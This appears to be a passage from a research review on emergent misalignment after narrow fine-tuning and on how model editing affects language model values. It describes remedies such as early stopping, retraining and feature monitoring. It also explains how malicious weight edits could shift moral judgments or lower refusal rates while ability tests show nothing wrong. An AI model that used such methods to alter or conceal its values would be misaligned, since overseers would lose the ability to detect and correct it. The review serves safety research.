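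Larger models may also be easier to correct. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many training examples it took to reduce risky dispositions in Qwen2.5 models to a target level. Larger models needed fewer examples. The fitted exponent was −0.52, so a model ten times larger would need about 30 per cent as many. The paper describes the fit as a summary rather than an established law. Still, as with rebound, larger models may seem more fragile partly because they learn faster.

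Another possible cause, suggested by the persona explanation, is that a larger model's values depend more on one unified persona. If so, its answers should be more consistent, but a change to that persona should also affect more of them. Consistency could then make values less robust to narrow training. This is speculative, because none of these experiments compared a model's consistency before fine-tuning with how far the misalignment spread.

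### Newer and larger models

The effect persists in newer models. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time in GPT-4o and about 50 per cent in the more recent GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in both of these models, as well as in Qwen3 235B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. These results fit the claim that very large models are vulnerable, but without small models for comparison, they do not show that size is the reason.

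Researchers outside the companies cannot easily fine-tune the most advanced models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 as the largest frontier model that OpenAI's public service allows customers to fine-tune. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Anthropic and Google offer no such service for their frontier models. The evidence is therefore largely missing the models with the most extensive post-training, whose values developers have had the most opportunity to make robust.

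### Stopping before the values change

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than the one trained on secure code. Seven runs on open models ended with a misaligned model. Stopping at that earlier checkpoint kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill in five of these runs, and 75 and 87 per cent in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the skill by step 8 of 40, when the gap in misalignment between its insecure and secure versions was still near zero.

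A checkpoint without a significant gap may still be unsafe, because a small gap can go undetected. The search also started from the end of training and accepted the first checkpoint that passed, which favours checkpoints that pass by chance. A fairer test would choose the stopping point using one set of prompts and measure alignment on another.

Stopping training early may also leave some misalignment hidden. When a system prompt told the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, 45 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 36 per cent for the secure version and 74 per cent for the fully trained one. But early-stopped Qwen3 235B behaved much more like its fully trained version under hostile prompts, so stopping early seems to have suppressed its misalignment without preventing it.

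Early stopping worked much less well for models trained to give bad medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared after about 39 per cent of the reduction in training loss, and no model could complete 90 per cent of the reduction without becoming misaligned. This is unsurprising, since the skill being taught is itself harmful to people.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, misalignment increased as the models' error on the narrow training data fell. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, looking for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. On their larger question sets, the greatest improvement in alignment was only about two to five points out of 100. This doesn't necessarily contradict the early-stopping result, because training can keep making a model's answers more like the examples after it has mastered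 the skill. But it suggests that stopping early limits how much the model learns from the data, without confining the effects to code.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default. This cut the misalignment gap by 76.5 per cent, from 2.38 to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7 per cent of the coding skill. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

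### Other remedies

Retraining can also reduce misalignment after it appears. Wang and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After training on 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This quick recovery resembles rebound and suggests that the original values were still easy to restore.

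Checking the training data helps too. A behavioural test may miss an early problem. When good and bad data were mixed, misalignment became visible once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active with only 5 per cent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring such features could therefore give an earlier warning, at least for misbehaviour that researchers already know how to recognise.

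Other methods intervene during training. Concept ablation removes selected internal directions while the model learns, so that training cannot easily use them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes earlier work in which concept ablation reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5 Coder 32B and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The method requires access to the network's internals, and someone must identify the directions for each model.

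Inoculation prompting, which needs no such access, adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to associate it with the instruction. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction in misalignment from about 20 to 3 per cent in GPT-4.1 mini, but the right prompt could bring much of it back.

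## Side effects of model editing on values

Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples can change values that don't appear in the examples. Model editing is a smaller intervention, meant to change one fact or judgment and nothing else. Developers want it because facts go out of date and retraining is expensive. If a company appoints a new chief executive, an edit can replace the old name without retraining. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made ten edits to Llama-2-7B in about two minutes.

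Model editing is meant to change its target and leave everything else the same, including the model's values, so an edit also tests how robust those values are. Most of the evidence comes from factual edits to models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the few comparisons between model sizes have conflicting results.

### How a rank-one edit works

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts editing methods into four groups. The first group finds the weights associated with a fact and changes them. The second trains another network to predict the right weight change, the third adds new parameters beside the old ones, and the fourth stores new facts in an external memory. The first group includes ROME, which makes one edit at a time, and MEMIT, which can make many at once and spreads them over several layers.

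ROME treats part of a layer as a lookup table. An input vector, the key k, represents the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower. The weight matrix W turns k into an output vector, v, which encodes what the model associates with that subject. Researchers call v a "value", but the term has no moral sense here. An edit should give one key a new output and change the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

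Suppose that W is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and that the edit should send (1, 0) to (1, 1). The simplest way is to add the first input coordinate to the second output:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂ + x₁)

The edit works, and the key (0, 1) keeps its old output because its first coordinate is zero. But the edit also changes the output for an unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4). This key overlaps with the edited one, so its output receives 60 per cent of the change.

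ROME chooses its update more carefully. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, analyse the formula behind it. If the edit gives key kₑ the new output vₑ, the output for any other key k changes by

p · (vₑ − Wkₑ), where p = (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The matrix C summarizes the keys the layer already stores, and p measures the overlap. The edit is "rank one" because it moves every output along the same line, though by different amounts.

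If C is built from only the two keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the formula adds x₁ − 0.75x₂ to the second output instead of x₁. The edited key (1, 0) still maps to (1, 1), and the output for (0.6, 0.8) doesn't change, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But the output for (0, 1) drops to (0, 0.25). An edit to a two-dimensional layer cannot leave the outputs for all other keys unchanged, and real layers have the same problem because they store more associations than they have dimensions.

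### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures. Reliability is the share of edited prompts that get the new answer, and generalization is the share of reworded prompts that do. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts whose answer does not change.

High locality is easier to achieve if an edit barely generalizes. *ALOE* (2026) describes a method that kept locality at 0.98 or higher through as many as 1,301 factual edits to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method's generalization was only 0.22 to 0.47, so the edited models failed to give the new answer to most reworded prompts.

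It is also harder to decide which prompts are unrelated to a moral edit. If an edit makes a model excuse cheating on an exam, a change in its answers about plagiarism might be a side effect or a consistent application of the new judgment.

### Overlap in larger models

Larger models have more dimensions, so their keys might overlap less and edits to them might have fewer side effects. Hu and colleagues tested whether the keys overlap less. They computed p, a measure of this overlap, for every pair among 128 pieces of factual knowledge, in models from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, p tended to cluster more sharply around zero as model size increased.

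This supports the hypothesis, but the statistic used, kurtosis, describes the shape of a distribution and does not depend on its scale, so doubling every p would leave it unchanged. The plots of individual pairs also look cleaner for larger models, which is better evidence that overlap falls.

Some overlaps persisted at every model size. In the first layer of GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-2, the overlap p between the keys for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. Editing that layer to make French one man's native language would do the same for the other. All the keys came from factual statements, and moral concepts may behave differently. Honesty matters in many situations, so one would expect, and even want, the keys for those situations to overlap.

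Ren and colleagues give a reason to doubt that making models larger prevents these side effects. A layer's activity varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If activity in one direction is typically around 10, an edit that shifts it by 0.1 makes little difference, but if it is typically around 0.01, the same shift is ten times the normal signal. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B that they list, the strongest direction was more than four million times as strong as the weakest. They found similar patterns in models of other sizes and designs. They do not assume that the weak directions carry meaning, so the result shows where an edit could do damage but not that it damages values.

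### Collapse after one factual edit

A single edit can make a model stop producing coherent text. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) saw this happen when they used the editing method ROME to teach the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. Only certain edits did this, but they found some in all three models they tested, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

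Locality scores can miss such a collapse. After one edit to GPT-2 XL, about which company makes a product called Motion, locality was a perfect 1. But the model's perplexity was 6,275, meaning it predicted ordinary text about as well as if it were choosing among 6,275 equally likely words at each step. It scored 54.6 per cent on a test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50. After another edit, which changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, locality was 0, yet the model scored 70.8 per cent on the same test.

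### Collapse after many factual edits

Li and colleagues edited models one fact at a time and tracked their general abilities. Before any edits, Llama-2-7B scored 45.9 per cent on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. With the editing method ROME, its score fell to 44.2 after 20 edits, 27.0 after 50 and almost zero after 100, when the model often returned nothing. With MEMIT, its score held up through 100 edits but was zero after 500. Two other methods left its score almost unchanged after 1,000 edits, though one of them reduced Mistral 7B's score to zero after 20.

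Newer methods can make far more edits. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that its method preserved the general abilities of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, through 100,000 edits, while performance under two competing methods fell sharply after 20,000. Some methods still cause collapse much sooner. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two competing methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks within 100 edits, while the paper's own method kept scores close to the original through 500. Both favorable results come from researchers testing their own methods, who have an incentive to choose conditions that suit them. Ren and colleagues, who compared existing methods, found that weight edits consistently damaged core abilities and that a simple system for looking up new facts did better.

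### Model size and instruction tuning

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* concludes that larger models resist editing better. Li and colleagues based this on six sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models. The table shows the models' MMLU scores; guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Pythia model | No edits | After 10 ROME edits | After 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 24.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 |
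| 410M | 26.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| 1B | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 2.8B | 28.0 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
| 6.9B | 25.7 | 1.9 | 25.6 |
| 12B | 26.2 | 2.6 | 25.9 |

The scores do not support the conclusion. With ROME, the two middle sizes did best, and the two largest collapsed along with the two smallest. On a reasoning test, all six scored below 1 per cent after ten ROME edits. With MEMIT, size made no clear difference, as Li and colleagues say. Every model scored close to chance before the edits, so the test could detect a breakdown but not a gradual loss of knowledge. The published MEMIT results for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models are identical on all four benchmarks, which is probably a copying error.

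Model family mattered more than size. Llama-2-7B lost less than two points after 20 ROME edits, whereas the Pythia model of about the same size was useless after ten.

Li and colleagues also conclude that instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, decline more slowly than base models, but the evidence is mixed. After 100 edits to Mistral 7B with ROME, the instruction-tuned version scored 18.8 per cent on MMLU and the base version scored zero. With MEMIT, the instruction-tuned version scored zero and the base version scored 24.6 per cent.

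Later comparisons conflict too. In *REPAIR* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did about as well as 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on locality after a few edits but collapsed after many. The three models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) tested four models on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Llama 3 8B started with the highest score and stayed stable for about 5,000 edits, then fell sharply to the level of the other three. Its drop was the largest, but that may partly reflect its higher starting score.

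### Safety scores after factual edits

A factual edit unrelated to safety might still weaken a model's safety training. Li and colleagues conclude that a few dozen edits can do this. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models choose true answers over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether they recognize hateful statements.

In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the TruthfulQA score fell from 30.2 to 25.0 per cent after 50 ROME edits. By then the model had also lost much of its general knowledge, so the fall need not reflect a change in its values. The MEMIT result is more persuasive evidence of such a change, because after 100 edits the TruthfulQA score was down to 24.7 per cent while the MMLU score had hardly moved, from 45.2 to 44.9.

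The ToxiGen results mean little. Many of the badly damaged models scored either 43.3 or 56.7 per cent. These two scores add up to 100, as they would if some models gave every statement one label and the rest gave every statement the other. The unedited base model scored 42.8 per cent, so it showed no skill at the task that editing could have damaged.

Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, measured harmful output directly and found that edited versions of Llama-2-7B gave more harmful responses. This is stronger evidence than a multiple-choice score that editing makes models less safe, but testing one model cannot establish how the effect changes with model size.

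### Editing a moral judgment

Moral edits change a model's values on purpose, so the question is how far the change spreads. Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote more than 1,200 edits for *CounterMoral* that replace a common moral judgment with an unusual one. For instance, an edited model should complete a sentence about cheating on an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

After an edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new judgment almost every time for the exact wording, 79 per cent of the time when only the verb changed, and 27 per cent of the time when the description of the action changed. ROME attaches an edit to the key for a particular phrase, and "bending the rules during an exam" has a different key from "cheating", so the edit changed what the model said about a phrase more than its view of cheating. Training small add-on weights worked much better, at 93 per cent when the verb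 changed and 86 per cent when the description changed.

To measure side effects, Ripa and Davies checked how much the edit changed the probability of the original judgment in ten similar situations it should not affect. The average change with ROME was only 0.0004. But a word with a probability of 0.001 can fall by at most 0.001, so this locality test cannot rule out a substantial relative change. Ripa and Davies also call the test limited.

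They also repeated the ROME test on Llama-2-7B, using 30 actions from each of four ethical theories. The new judgment carried over to reworded actions 47 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent in GPT-2 XL. The side-effect score was also higher, at 0.0014 compared with 0.0003. A larger model may apply an edited judgment more consistently but with more side effects. However, the two models also differ in family and training, and both side-effect scores are tiny.

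### Spread to other moral questions

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found much wider effects. They edited either what a model would do in a situation or how it judged an action, in a benevolent or harmful direction. ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning usually produced the intended change in open models, most of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

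A single edit also changed the models' accuracy on other moral tests, which covered everyday social norms, fairness and difficult dilemmas. Judgments about justice and virtue changed most easily, while those about duties were harder to change. But general ability hardly changed. In Llama 3 8B, average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of the original, whichever direction the edit took. The result on one of these, a mathematics test, deserves little weight because the unedited model scored 99.6 per cent, which is implausibly high for a model of this kind.

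These results suggest that an edit can shift a model's moral judgments while leaving its abilities intact. But many of the moral test questions have much the same form as the edited question, so an edit could instead have taught the model to favour one verdict on questions of that form. A control edit that reversed a non-moral verdict in the same format would help distinguish the two explanations.

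This spread resembles emergent misalignment, though it came from editing one judgment rather than training on thousands of examples. It conflicts with the tiny side effects reported in *CounterMoral*. Different measures probably explain much of the conflict, since Huang and colleagues counted changed verdicts, while *CounterMoral* measured small differences in the probability of particular words.

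### What ordinary tests can miss

After an edit, a model can do as well as before on tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge and still give worse advice about whether to deceive a colleague. Huang and colleagues warn that this would make a malicious edit hard to detect, because anyone who checked only the model's abilities would see nothing wrong.

Even a test on the right subject can miss a change if it records only the most likely answer. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95 per cent of the time, and edits reduce this to 60 per cent. Refusal is still the most likely answer, so measured locality is still perfect, but the model now complies eight times as often. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that small shifts in the probabilities of answers nobody meant to change may accumulate over many edits until they show up as a loss of locality.

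A rise in a safety score after editing can also be misleading. After 100 ROME edits, the chat version of Llama-2-7B regained nearly all of its lost TruthfulQA score, but it could no longer answer knowledge questions. Li and colleagues suspect that the score improved because the model was damaged. Safety and ability scores are therefore hard to interpret separately.

### Edits to models above 13 billion parameters

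Some studies from 2025 and 2026 edit larger models, but mostly to change facts. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) covers three models with 20 to 35 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS 20B. It measures whether each edit succeeds, generalizes and leaves similar facts unchanged, and none of these measures would detect a change in values.

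Those three models also differ from the smaller ones in using a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *MoEEdit* (2026) explains that editing one expert can disturb how the model assigns tokens to experts, which risks changing unrelated behavior and making the model less stable overall. Results from ordinary models may therefore not apply to large models with this design.

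Huang and colleagues tested 20 proprietary models and found that newer ones, especially those with strong reasoning, were better at resisting harmful changes. But outsiders cannot alter these models' weights, so the researchers put the new behaviour in the prompt. The experiments on Republican and Democratic survey answers showed that a model that resists prompts may not resist changes to its weights.

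The only direct comparison of moral edits to the weights by model size is between GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, and it covers single edits. Ripa and Davies also used MEMIT to make up to 300 moral edits at once, but only in GPT-2 XL. The new judgments appeared 93 per cent of the time. There is therefore no evidence on whether larger models' values are more or less robust to many moral edits.
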